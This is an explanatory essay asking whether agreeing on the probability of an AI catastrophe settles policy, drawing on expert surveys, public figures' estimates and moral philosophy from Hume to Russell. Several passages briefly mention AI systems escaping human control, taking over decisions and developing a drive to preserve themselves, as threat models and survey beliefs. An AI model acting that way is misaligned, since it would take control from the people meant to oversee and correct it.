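# Does agreement on the probability of an AI catastrophe settle what to do about it?

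## What does it mean to agree on the probability of an AI catastrophe?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms people at nearly all mental work, and some of their researchers think the attempt could kill everyone. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) uses a list of four possible causes: AI systems that escape human control, competition that pushes companies or armies to deploy unsafe systems, accidents inside the organisations that build AI, and people who deliberately use AI to do mass harm, for instance with an engineered pathogen. Many people in this debate give a p(doom), the half-joking name for their probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

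Suppose Ruth and Omar both put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 20%. Ruth wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI, while Omar wants companies to build it sooner. The first explanation to rule out is that they don't agree about the danger, because each is estimating the probability of something different.

### What a 20% probability is

A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain can look back at thousands of similar days, but nobody has a record of past civilisations that built machines cleverer than themselves. A p(doom), or probability of an AI catastrophe, is therefore a subjective probability, which measures how confident one person is that the catastrophe will happen. Someone who gives 20% is as confident of it as they would be of drawing a red ball, blindfolded, from a bag of 20 red balls and 80 white ones.

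A person's probability for a catastrophe has to be consistent with their other probabilities. Someone who gives the catastrophe 20% must give 80% to its absence, and can't give more than 20% to extinction, since extinction is one form the catastrophe could take. Within rules like these, people can reach the same figure for very different reasons. Ruth may have reached 20% through a detailed account of how AI systems slip out of control, while Omar may have chosen it because he has very little idea and thinks 1% would be overconfident.

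### Which event, by when, and if who does what?

Growiec and Prettner (2026) write in *The Economics of p(doom)* that the term typically refers to human extinction within the 21st century. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, uses it for any existential catastrophe caused by AI. This is broader, because existential catastrophe is usually defined to include futures in which people survive but are permanently stuck in a drastically worse condition. So Ruth's 20% might be entirely the chance of extinction, while Omar's combines a 2% chance of extinction with an 18% chance that people survive but AI systems run everything and people have no say.

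*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity? (2026)* points out that a disaster could kill billions without causing extinction, and that civilisation could collapse without the species dying out. Pollsters who ask about such events separately get answers that nobody could combine into one figure. In the Institute for Security and Technology's survey behind *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 33% of respondents expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it. A separate question asked about a catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people, or about one in 800 of the world's population, and 40% saw at least a 5% chance of one by 2050.

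The period matters just as much. A constant yearly risk is unrealistic, but it makes the difference easy to calculate. If Ruth means 20% within ten years, her estimate then implies a yearly risk of about 2.2% and a total of about 81% by 2100. If Omar means 20% by 2100, his implies a yearly risk of about 0.3% and only 3% over the next ten years. The period can also easily change when people repeat an estimate. In the text of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger puts the chance of extinction "within the next decade" at more than 10%. The wording in the summary above the text is "this decade", which shortens the period from ten years to about four.

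A forecast of catastrophe also depends on what it assumes about how people will react to the danger. Suppose Ruth thinks there is an even chance that governments impose strict controls, and that the risk is 5% with the controls and 35% without them. Her overall figure is the average, 20%. Omar's 20% assumes that present policy continues. Ruth would say 35% on that assumption, so their matching figures hide a 15-point disagreement.

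Real estimates also differ in the periods they cover and the conditions they assume. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete? (2026)* gives one estimate of about 50% with no stated period and another of 70% within three years, which reportedly holds only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Changing the conditions can also change the estimates of a single group. According to *Preprint warns of catastrophic AI risks if no action is taken*, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk and put 18 of them above a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years if nobody acts to reduce them. With practical countermeasures in place, that number fell to five.

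### What experts currently estimate

The newest large survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers repeatedly. It ran the survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026, so the answers predate the AI systems of the past two years. The Czech news site Smartmania reports in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* that 1,489 people answered the question about extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, with a median estimate of 10% and a mean of 18%. About a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted took part.

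AI Impacts keeps its questions almost identical from year to year, according to its *FAQ*, so the wording was probably the same as in 2023. Kauk reproduces the 2023 question, which asked respondents how likely they thought it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

That question specifies no time period, makes no assumption about policy, and joins two events with an "or". In 2023, 1,321 researchers answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. If the wording did stay the same, the median doubled in a little over a year while the mean hardly moved. In both years the mean is well above the median because a minority gave very high answers. A median of 10% therefore marks the middle of the field's answers but is no evidence that researchers agree on 10%.

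The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked its standing panel of experts a narrower question between 19 May and 10 June 2026: how likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within a five-year period? The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median forecasts for two cases. If AI progress is slow and AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. The institute does not say how many experts gave the forecasts behind these medians. An earlier round, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), was answered by 277 experts, including computer scientists, economists, people from industry and think-tank staff.

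The institute and AI Impacts define catastrophe differently, so the institute's 2% shouldn't be read as a milder answer to the question AI Impacts asked. AI Impacts counts a permanent loss of control even if nobody dies, which the institute does not. The institute's definition also covers a disaster that kills a fifth of humanity and leaves the rest to rebuild, which falls outside AI Impacts' definition. The panel's written reasons also show the problem of reactions. Some members expected warning events to lead to protective rules before any disaster could kill a tenth of the world's population. A low forecast made for that reason depends partly on confidence in governments, so a person could hold it and still think the technology extremely dangerous.

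Smaller, more recent polls show the same wide spread of estimates. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10% or more. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put it at 60–80%, others thought it was low, and others thought too little is known to give a number.

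The 10% figure appears so often in this debate that readers can mistake it for a consensus. People use it to refer to different things, including these four.

| Source | Figure | Event | Period | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, in Smartmania | 10% (median) | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 10% (median) | More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years | By 2100 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 |
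| Hubinger, in L.A. Times | Over 10% | Extinction | Ten years | None stated |
| The 272 experts, in *Preprint warns of catastrophic AI risks if no action is taken* | Over 10% for each of 18 risks | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights | Five years | No action to reduce the risk |

People who quote such figures often change them without noticing. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which opposes building superhuman AI with present methods, cites the AI Impacts median as a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all if we keep building it". The AI Impacts figure also covers disempowerment, and AI Impacts never set the condition that we keep building the technology. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports the last row of the table as a single 10% chance of catastrophic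 harm. But the experts gave more than 10% to each of 18 risks separately, so the chance of at least one of them must be higher than 10% and could be much higher.

### Responses and stances

Ruth's halt and Omar's speed-up are both policy responses, meaning things a society does about AI development. The four broad responses are to halt development, slow it, continue it with safeguards, or accelerate it. A halt can be permanent, or it can be a pause with an end date or a condition for restarting.

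Surveys about AI policy offer different sets of options. Field asked 111 AI experts when humanity should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The choices were never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, and as fast as possible. Someone who picks "eventually, but not soon" could favour either a long pause or a gradual slowdown. Cybernews asked about pace instead. Nearly 40% of the researchers it surveyed wanted to slow development of the most powerful models, 15.7% wanted a temporary suspension and a quarter wanted to keep the current speed.

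A personal stance is how someone lives and works in light of the risk. Withdrawal means no longer taking part, either in building AI or in trying to change its course. Engagement means working to lower the risk through research, regulation, campaigning or a job inside a company. Acceleration means trying to bring about advanced AI sooner.

Supporting a halt is different from withdrawing, though the two lists are easy to confuse because both words sound like stopping. Someone who spends every weekend campaigning for a halt is engaged. So is a researcher who resigns from an AI company to press for government oversight, and so is the former colleague who stays because the work there seems to reduce the danger. Smartmania reports examples of both resigning and staying. Someone who thinks a halt is right, but expects it never to come and leaves to restore boats, has withdrawn. A person can also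 believe that society should accelerate and do nothing to help.

### Three kinds of claim

"There is a 20% chance that AI will cause human extinction before 2100" is a descriptive claim, one about what is or probably will be true. "Human extinction would be worse than a hundred years of poverty" is an evaluative claim, one about how good or bad something is. "Governments should ban the training of more powerful AI" is a recommendation, a claim about what someone should do.

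A p(doom) is meant to be descriptive, but the word "doom" also implies a judgment about how bad an outcome is. If AI systems peacefully and permanently took over the world's governments, and people became healthier and richer than they have ever been, Ruth might call this a drastic loss of humanity's prospects, while Omar might call it a fair bargain. They could agree on the probability of every possible future and still report different p(doom)s, because they disagree about which futures count as doom. They can avoid this problem by describing the event in terms they can both apply before deciding how bad it would be, such as "no human being is left alive" or "humans can no longer overrule the AI systems that govern them and have no way to recover that power".

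Suppose Ruth and Omar both define a catastrophe as an event before 2100 in which AI either kills every human being or permanently takes control of the world away from humans. They also both assume that governments and companies keep their current policies. They recalculate on this basis, and each still arrives at 20%. They now fully agree on a descriptive claim, including the event, the date and the condition, but Ruth still wants a halt and Omar still wants to go faster.

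## Do people with similar estimates favour similar responses?

Real people with overlapping estimates disagree as sharply as the imaginary Ruth and Omar. Growiec and Prettner report that the heads of three AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI, have mentioned probabilities of about 10–25% in interviews, and that all three were still developing AI as of April 2026. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, puts the probability at about 20%. But in October 2025 he signed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, until most scientists agree that companies can build it safely and the public strongly supports it.

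### How similar are these estimates?

Growiec and Prettner took the individual figures from a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt. Their table has no separate figure for Altman. In a January 2023 interview, he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", which isn't a probability. Musk told a conference in March 2024 that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10% or 20%, and that he thought the likely good outcome outweighed the bad one.

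Amodei's range, from a podcast interview in October 2023, covers more than extinction. He was estimating the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, either because an AI system misbehaves or because people or countries misuse it. In September 2025 he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Amodei may therefore think extinction no more likely than Musk does, even though his figure is 25% and Musk's is 10%.

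Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has put his p(doom) at roughly 10%. In a November 2023 essay he proposed "d/acc", where the d stands for "defensive" and "decentralised", among other things. He wants society to speed up technology selectively, favouring technologies that protect people, such as better cybersecurity and defences against pandemics. He also distrusts plans that give a small group extreme power in the hope that it will behave well, an objection that applies to some safety proposals as well as to some companies.

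People can also reach similar totals from different forecasts. Growiec and Prettner divide the route to catastrophe into steps. First, AI that can do all economically valuable work arrives. It then takes over the important decisions. Finally, either its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start, or they come to conflict later and nobody can correct them. Suppose the AI is certain to arrive and has a 30% chance of taking over. If it does take over, there is a 30% chance that its goals are bad from the start and, if they start out good, a 50% chance of later failure. The total is about 20%. Putting 50% on every step gives about 19%. Growiec and Prettner match the first set of numbers to Amodei's estimate and the second to Bengio's, though they warn readers not to attribute the numbers to either man. Someone with the first view is sure that powerful AI will arrive and may care most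 about who builds it. Someone with the second thinks there is an even chance that it won't arrive in the period, and may find a halt easier to imagine.

### Did Amodei's estimate change when his policy did?

Amodei changed his recommendations during 2026, so his essays could show whether a change of policy follows a change of estimate. In January he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of powerful AI. The Irish Times' *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026) quotes his view that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". But he did not give a probability, and he wrote in the essay that "nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood".

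Amodei at that point wanted to intervene "as surgically as possible", through limited laws and voluntary steps by companies. Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, notes that he cited California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as examples, because some of their requirements apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the essay was worth reading more for its remedies than for its warnings.

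By the summer, Amodei was writing about how much more slowly political institutions move than AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared these institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He wrote that in four years AI models had gone from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

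Then, on 12 September, he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI lists his three proposals in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026): outside evaluators working within AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for its competitors. Evaluators don't slow a company down by themselves, so the slowdown he proposed still depends on other companies and governments.

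Amodei gave no probability in his January essay, so it can't be used to tell whether his estimate has changed since. His published reasons suggest other explanations for his change of position. In September he wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, "is starting to happen across the industry". A person can keep the same p(doom) but value extra time more because they now think that the danger will come sooner, or that governments are too slow to respond in time.

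The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for years a leading advocate of reducing existential risk, seems to have moved in the opposite direction, also without lowering his estimate. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström discusses a recent paper in which Bostrom mostly favours building superintelligence early. According to Häggström, Bostrom hasn't withdrawn his view that AI could well cause extinction. Bostrom weighs that risk against the lives that superintelligence might extend, counting only people who are alive today. He leaves the interests of future generations for later work, so the paper may not be his final recommendation.

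### Evidence from groups of experts

The examples of a few famous people show that people with similar estimates can favour different responses, but not how common this is. Field emailed his survey to 1,090 people, mostly people who had written machine-learning papers, and about one in ten replied. He asked them when humanity should build AGI and had them rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

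Field found two clusters of opinion. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, and that people can switch off any system that misbehaves. They also tend to want AGI sooner. People in the other cluster see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself, and they put more weight on precaution. Respondents who wanted AGI soon gave an average rating of 3.4 to the statement that we can always turn our AIs off, while those who never wanted it gave 1.8.

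Beliefs about the danger are correlated with preferences about pace, though perhaps loosely. Field drew a link between two answers if their correlation was at least 0.25. At that minimum, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other, so people with similar beliefs could still want different things. None of the nine statements measures p(doom) as a number. The closest is that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated", and two people could both reject it even if one puts the risk at 5% and the other at 50%.

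In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied arguments instead of questionnaires. They used AI models to extract guests' arguments from episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast released between April 2018 and March 2026. The models broke each argument into premises and sorted these into five types: current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and evaluations. The researchers then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for the premises on which each pair conflicted.

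Of 9,182 pairs, 7,526 reached contradictory conclusions. The researchers separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if the speakers settled another point. On average, 40% of the root disagreements were about causal beliefs, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts and only 11% about evaluations. In one pair, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for countermeasures to keep up, while Yampolskiy argues that an existential disaster allows no second chance.

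People may seem to agree in a transcript only because they left their values unstated. Koçak and colleagues had the models infer missing premises, and found that speakers had left 43% of the evaluative premises implicit. In a different debate, about whether AI companions can replace human relationships, conflicts over values made up a much larger share of the disagreements, about a third. So the method can detect differences in values, even if it misses some.

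However, Koçak and colleagues chose pairs who disagreed about the risk, so most of their disagreements were likely to be about the risk itself. The study gives good evidence that forecasts and causal beliefs drive disagreements about the size of the danger, but it can't show what two people would still disagree about if they agreed on the size, or why they might favour different responses.

Neither study measures the correlation between p(doom) and support for slowing AI. To test this directly, researchers would ask each person how probable they think the same event is and which policy they prefer, then compare the policy preferences of people who gave the same probability.

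### Do accelerationists and their opponents disagree about facts or values?

Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, thinks the dispute is mostly about facts. In *Winning the power to lose* (2025), she imagines a dog that escapes from its owner and runs onto a road. The dog has won the struggle for control, but if it wants to stay alive, whether it is better off depends on how dangerous the road is.

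Grace argues that the two sides of the AI dispute share an interest, because nearly everyone wants a great future and nobody gains by being dead. If a false alarm stops AI, the people who raised it also lose AI's benefits, and if AI kills everyone, the accelerationists die too. Each side should therefore want the decision to go to whoever is right about the danger, even if that is the other side. She doesn't claim this about power struggles in general, since in most of them one side gains at the other's expense.

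Matthew Barnett, who co-founded an AI start-up and favours acceleration, replied under Grace's post that his disagreements with others often come down to values as well as facts. He argued that two people could agree on every prediction and still differ on how much it matters if slowing AI delays medical treatments that would have saved people's ageing parents and billions of others. They could also disagree about how bad it would be for AI systems with goals unlike ours to replace us. Barnett (2026) later based his case in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* largely on benefits to people alive today, such as faster medical progress and greater prosperity.

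But Barnett also disagrees with many of his opponents about the facts. He put the chance that AI directly causes human extinction within 30 years at about 4%, and he doubted that a one-year pause would reduce it much. He argued that safety research depends on feedback from building and using AI, which a pause would interrupt. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered that a well-timed two-year pause could cut the risk of an AI takeover by about half, or perhaps a third. Barnett eventually told him that their core disagreement was probably about facts, namely how much a delay would help.

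In a discussion with Barnett, Greenblatt guessed that by common-sense values, avoiding a year's delay is worth accepting about 0.1 percentage points of extra existential risk. Barnett thought the figure was closer to 1 point. A two-year pause would then have to cut the risk by more than 0.2 points to be worthwhile on Greenblatt's figure, and by more than 2 points on Barnett's.

If the risk is 4% and the pause cuts it to 3.9%, the pause isn't worthwhile on either figure, so the tenfold difference in values doesn't matter. If the pause cuts the risk to 3.5%, it is worthwhile on Greenblatt's figure but not on Barnett's, and they would disagree purely because of their values. If it cuts the risk to 2%, it is clearly worthwhile on Greenblatt's figure and breaks even on Barnett's. Grace and Barnett can therefore each be right about some disputes, and agreement on the 4% doesn't show which of them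 is right about a particular one.

Other readers of Grace's post had the same argument. Adam Kaufman wrote that some people would happily accept a 50% chance of death for a 50% chance of superintelligence that shares human goals, while others wouldn't accept a 10% chance of extinction for a 90% chance of utopia. Knight Lee replied that accelerationists still tend to have a low p(doom), and that many who admit the danger race ahead because they expect a worse future if a rival country gets there first. That expectation is also a forecast, but Lee gave no data on how many people hold it.

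Some positions that sound like pure value judgments also contain a prediction. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a post about the effective accelerationism movement, singled out the claim that people needn't worry about creating intelligent machines without consciousness, because conscious machines would outcompete them. Someone could share the movement's enthusiasm for new kinds of conscious minds but oppose acceleration because they doubt that prediction.

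### Can a stance shape the estimate?

People may also settle on a response first and then adjust their estimate to fit. Häggström suspects something like this of Amodei. He thinks that Amodei has strong motives to press ahead, probably more from ambition than from money, and that intelligence doesn't protect anyone from motivated reasoning. In the January essay, Amodei said he was sceptical of arguments that disaster is inevitable because his long experience of building AI had taught him how often neat theories fail. Häggström replies that if this experience gives Amodei grounds for optimism, he should set them out so that others can check them.

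The pressure can also work in the other direction. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett complains that slowing AI has become a "sacred" value in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. He reports that a prominent member publicly called him a "sellout and traitor" for co-founding his company. If members risk that reaction for supporting acceleration, some may be reluctant to lower their estimates, or to admit that they have. Barnett has a stake in this dispute, as Amodei does in the other, and neither accusation shows that anyone's estimate changed.

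Field's survey has the same limitation. AI safety researchers rated their agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated at 1.6 out of 5 on average, while people in industry averaged 3.6. Working in a company may make people less worried, or worried people may choose safety research. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to record people's estimates before they took a job and again a few years later. The sample also included only about ten safety researchers.

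Oldenburg and Papyshev's *The Stories We Govern By* suggests a less personal reason why forecasts and policy preferences might be correlated. It examines how competing pictures of AI's future shape decisions about governing it, comparing people who warn of existential risk, accelerationists, and critics who focus on AI's present harms. Someone who accepts one of these pictures may adopt both a forecast and a policy from it, without deriving either from the other. The correlation would then reflect which picture people had accepted, and changing someone's forecast might not change the policy they favour.

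A stance can also affect an estimate without any bias, because the people who make estimates can affect the risk. The head of an AI company who believes its precautions make a disaster less likely should give a lower figure than if the company didn't exist. A campaigner who expects to win strict controls has a similar reason to lower theirs. Both could be wrong about their influence, but it's legitimate to take it into account.

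### Can people with different estimates support the same measure?

In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Reece (2026) quotes its statement that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new dangers, improve security and supervise the technology more closely. The sentence includes no probability, and it presents the extra time as a way to realise AI's potential. People who put the risk at 3% and people who put it at 40% could both sign the letter, because preparing to slow down is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down.

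People with different estimates have supported the same response in practice. In May 2023, many leading AI researchers and company heads declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Amodei and Bengio, as well as Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, and Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation published the statement. Growiec and Prettner's table lists Hinton's estimate as 50% and Hendrycks's as above 80%, though their estimates may have changed since they signed. The signatories agreed on a priority, which is a much weaker commitment than agreeing on a law.

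The surveys support the same conclusion. In Field's survey, 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, yet 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. In the Cybernews poll, about 55% of the researchers wanted a slowdown or a temporary suspension, but only a little over 40% put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% or more. Some of those who wanted to slow down must have put the chance below 10%.

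This kind of agreement may not last once people have to decide whether to use the measure. Two people who sign *Pacing the Frontier* both want the option to buy time, but one may want to use it immediately and the other only after an AI system has caused a serious accident.

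## Can a claim about risk imply a recommendation?

Ruth might sum up her case by saying, "AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone, so we should halt it." Suppose the 20% that she and Omar agree on is entirely the chance of extinction. Omar then accepts her premise, but he has to accept her conclusion only if it follows from that premise. A conclusion follows from its premises if there is no possible case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. It is easy to find such a case for Ruth's argument, so her conclusion does not follow.

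### What is missing from the argument?

Someone who thinks that humans do more harm than good could accept the 20% and see no need to prevent anything. So Ruth has to add that human extinction would be very bad. She probably left this out because almost everyone she talks to agrees, even if they disagree about how bad it would be.

Ruth also has to claim that a halt would lower the risk. It might not, if the work moved to countries that took no part or if armies continued it in secret. A halt would also do harm. If AI would have sped up medical research, some patients would die waiting for treatments. Omar can agree that extinction is worse than a delay in medicine and still oppose a halt, because it might remove only part of the 20% risk. Ruth must therefore claim that removing this part would outweigh the harm. Strict safeguards might remove nearly as much of the risk and do far less harm,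 so she must also claim that no other response would be as good.

Then there is the question of who "we" are. Somebody has to be able to impose the halt and has to have the right to do so. Enforcing a worldwide halt could mean searching private data centres or threatening a country that refuses to join. With these claims added, and a rule that connects them to action, Ruth's argument looks like this:

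| Claim | Kind |
|---|---|
| If present policies continue, there is a 20% chance that AI kills everyone before 2100. | Descriptive |
| It would be very bad if AI killed everyone. | Evaluative |
| A halt would lower the chance of this. | Descriptive |
| The reduction would be worth more than the halt would cost. | Evaluative, but depends on forecasts |
| No other response would be as good overall. | Evaluative, but depends on forecasts |
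| Governments can impose a halt. | Descriptive |
| Governments may impose a halt. | Already part of a recommendation |
| Governments should choose the best response that they can and may choose. | Recommendation |
| So governments should halt AI. | Recommendation |

The last line does follow from the others. "May" belongs with the recommendations because to say that governments may do something is to deny that they ought not to. Omar can accept the 20% and reject any of the seven premises below it. His own argument, "AI has an 80% chance of not killing everyone, so we should build it sooner," has similar gaps. He would need to add what people would gain by having it sooner, and whether hurrying would raise the risk.

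### Where does the "ought" come from?

The best-known complaint about arguments like Ruth's one-sentence version comes from the 18th-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of Virtue and Vice in general*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume wrote that every moral system he had read began with claims about what is or is not the case and then moved without notice to claims about what ought or ought not to be. He called the change "imperceptible" but "of the last consequence", meaning of the greatest importance. He asked authors to explain how an "ought" could follow from claims of an entirely different kind. Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought* gives the point's usual slogan, "No-Ought-From-Is". Philosophers also call the point Hume's Law.

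Hume went further and thought that nobody could find the wickedness of a deliberate murder by examining the facts of the case, because the wickedness lies in the disapproval people feel when they think about the murder. If he was right, then "human extinction would be very bad" can't come from facts alone either. But a reader can accept his point about deduction without accepting this theory about feelings.

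In *The Language of Morals* (1952), the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare explained the gap by looking at how people use moral words. He distinguished two elements in decisions, a principle of conduct and a statement of what each option would involve. Someone who decides not to say something because it is false is acting on a principle such as "never say what is false", and also has to know that this particular remark is false. Hare held that moral judgments are prescriptions, which guide action as commands do, so someone who sincerely agrees that they ought to halt a project also accepts the instruction to halt it. He argued that an argument can validly conclude with a command only if at least one of its premises contains a command. Ruth's 20% estimate contains no command, but her rule about choosing the best response does.

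In Hare's account, a moral prescription also applies to everyone in the same position. If Ruth thinks an American company should stop because its models carry a 20% risk, she must think the same of a Chinese company in the same circumstances. An obvious objection to Hare is that people often don't do what they believe they ought to. The head of an AI company who says that everyone should stop but carries on may be weak-willed. Or they may mean only that all the companies should stop together, not that their own should stop alone.

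### Can people agree on the facts and still disagree?

The philosopher Charles Stevenson (1963), in *Facts and Values*, distinguished two kinds of disagreement. People disagree in belief when their beliefs can't both be true and at least one of them wants to change the other's mind. They disagree in attitude when one favours something that the other opposes or favours less, and neither is willing to accept the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* quotes his example of a boy, John, whose mother doesn't want him to play football because it is dangerous. John agrees about the dangers but wants to play anyway.

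Most moral arguments involve both kinds of disagreement. In Stevenson's main example, a union thinks that a company ought to raise wages and the company thinks it ought not to. They may disagree in belief about how far the cost of living has risen or how much the company can afford. But their attitudes determine which beliefs are relevant. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will dismiss this, because it is unlikely to change either side's attitude to wages now. The argument also usually ends once the attitudes agree, even if the two sides still disagree about the cost of living. The people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* likewise did not need to agree on the probability of a catastrophe.

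Ruth and Omar agree on the number but have opposed attitudes. Attitudes often depend on beliefs. For example, a child who learns that a live coal burns stops wanting to touch it. Agreement about the risk can therefore bring agreement about the response, but Stevenson treats this as a psychological effect that logic doesn't guarantee. He wrote that when an argument about values begins, we usually don't know whether settling the facts will end it. If Omar used to put the risk at 1%, learning that it is 20% might turn him against acceleration. But if he has favoured acceleration while believing that the risk was 20%, the number gives him no new reason to change his mind.

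A dispute about attitudes can be a disagreement in belief. If Ruth thinks most voters would support a halt and Omar thinks they wouldn't, a good poll could settle their dispute, and the result wouldn't commit either of them to supporting a halt.

Stevenson thought that moral judgments consist at least partly of attitudes. Moral realists, who think that there are moral facts, can instead treat moral disagreement as a conflict of beliefs, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement*. They would say that either Ruth or Omar is mistaken about a moral fact. But that moral fact isn't about how probable extinction is, so agreeing on the 20% doesn't settle their dispute, whichever theory is right.

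### From "very bad" to "should"

Even if Omar comes to share Ruth's view of how bad extinction would be, he still hasn't accepted a recommendation. The Black Death was terrible, but nobody today has a duty to prevent it, because nobody can. Philosophers call this principle "ought implies can".

What "we" can do depends on who "we" are. A company can stop its own work but not its competitors'. A government can stop the companies on its own territory but has much less power over those abroad. The major governments might be able to halt AI together even though none could do it alone. "We can impose a halt" would then be true of them only jointly, and a single government should press for an agreement, which is a different recommendation from Ruth's.

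Being able to prevent something very bad doesn't always create a duty to prevent it either. A healthy person could save a stranger's life by donating a kidney, but most people think this would be generous but not required. Some ways of preventing a terrible outcome seem to be forbidden. Most people think a surgeon may not kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. So even if Ruth convinced Omar that a halt would have the best results overall, he could still object to the force governments would need to impose it.

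Consequentialists would not accept this objection, because they think that people should always do whatever has the best results. But their reply relies on a moral theory that Omar may reject, and a 20% chance of extinction is not evidence that the theory is true.

Governments can have a duty that individuals don't share. A dentist can agree that governments should halt AI without accepting that she should spend her evenings campaigning for a halt.

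### Can logic produce an "ought"?

Arthur Prior, a logician from New Zealand, thought he could refute Hume's Law with ordinary logic. Pigden (2025), in *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of Gillian Russell's book of the same name, presents Prior's case as a dilemma. The fact that tea-drinking is common in England implies that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot, because an "either ... or" statement is true whenever one half of it is. If that statement is a moral claim, Prior has derived a moral claim from a plain fact. If it isn't, he can still derive a moral conclusion from premises that aren't moral, because the statement and the claim that tea-drinking is not common in England together imply that all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

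Ruth can't derive her recommendation to halt AI this way. From the premise that the risk is 20%, she can infer that either the risk is 20% or governments ought to halt AI. But to infer from this that governments ought to halt AI, she would have to deny her own premise.

In *Logic and the autonomy of ethics* (1989), Pigden defends a modified form of Hume's Law. He points out that when Prior first derives the "either ... or" statement, the argument's validity doesn't depend on the statement's moral half. The argument would have been just as valid if Prior had written "are hedgehogs" instead of "ought to be shot".

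Russell, in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, gives a more general answer, which works by changing the moral standards while the facts stay the same. In a simple version for AI, there are two possible futures, one in which governments halt AI and one in which they don't, and the risk today is 20% in both. The moral standards determine which futures are ideal, and at least one must be. Russell counts "governments ought to halt AI" as true if they halt it in every ideal future, so it is true if only the future with the halt is ideal and false if only the other one is. The risk today is 20% in either case, because changing which future is ideal doesn't change any facts. Since the risk can be 20% when the recommendation is false, the recommendation doesn't follow from the risk.

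Russell calls a sentence normative if moving the mark can turn it from true to false. She proves that descriptive premises never imply a normative conclusion unless they guarantee it wherever the mark goes. Prior's "either ... or" statement falls under this exception because, if tea-drinking is common in England, the statement is true under any moral standards. In his second argument, moving the mark can make one of the premises false, so the premises taken together aren't purely descriptive and the argument isn't a counterexample.

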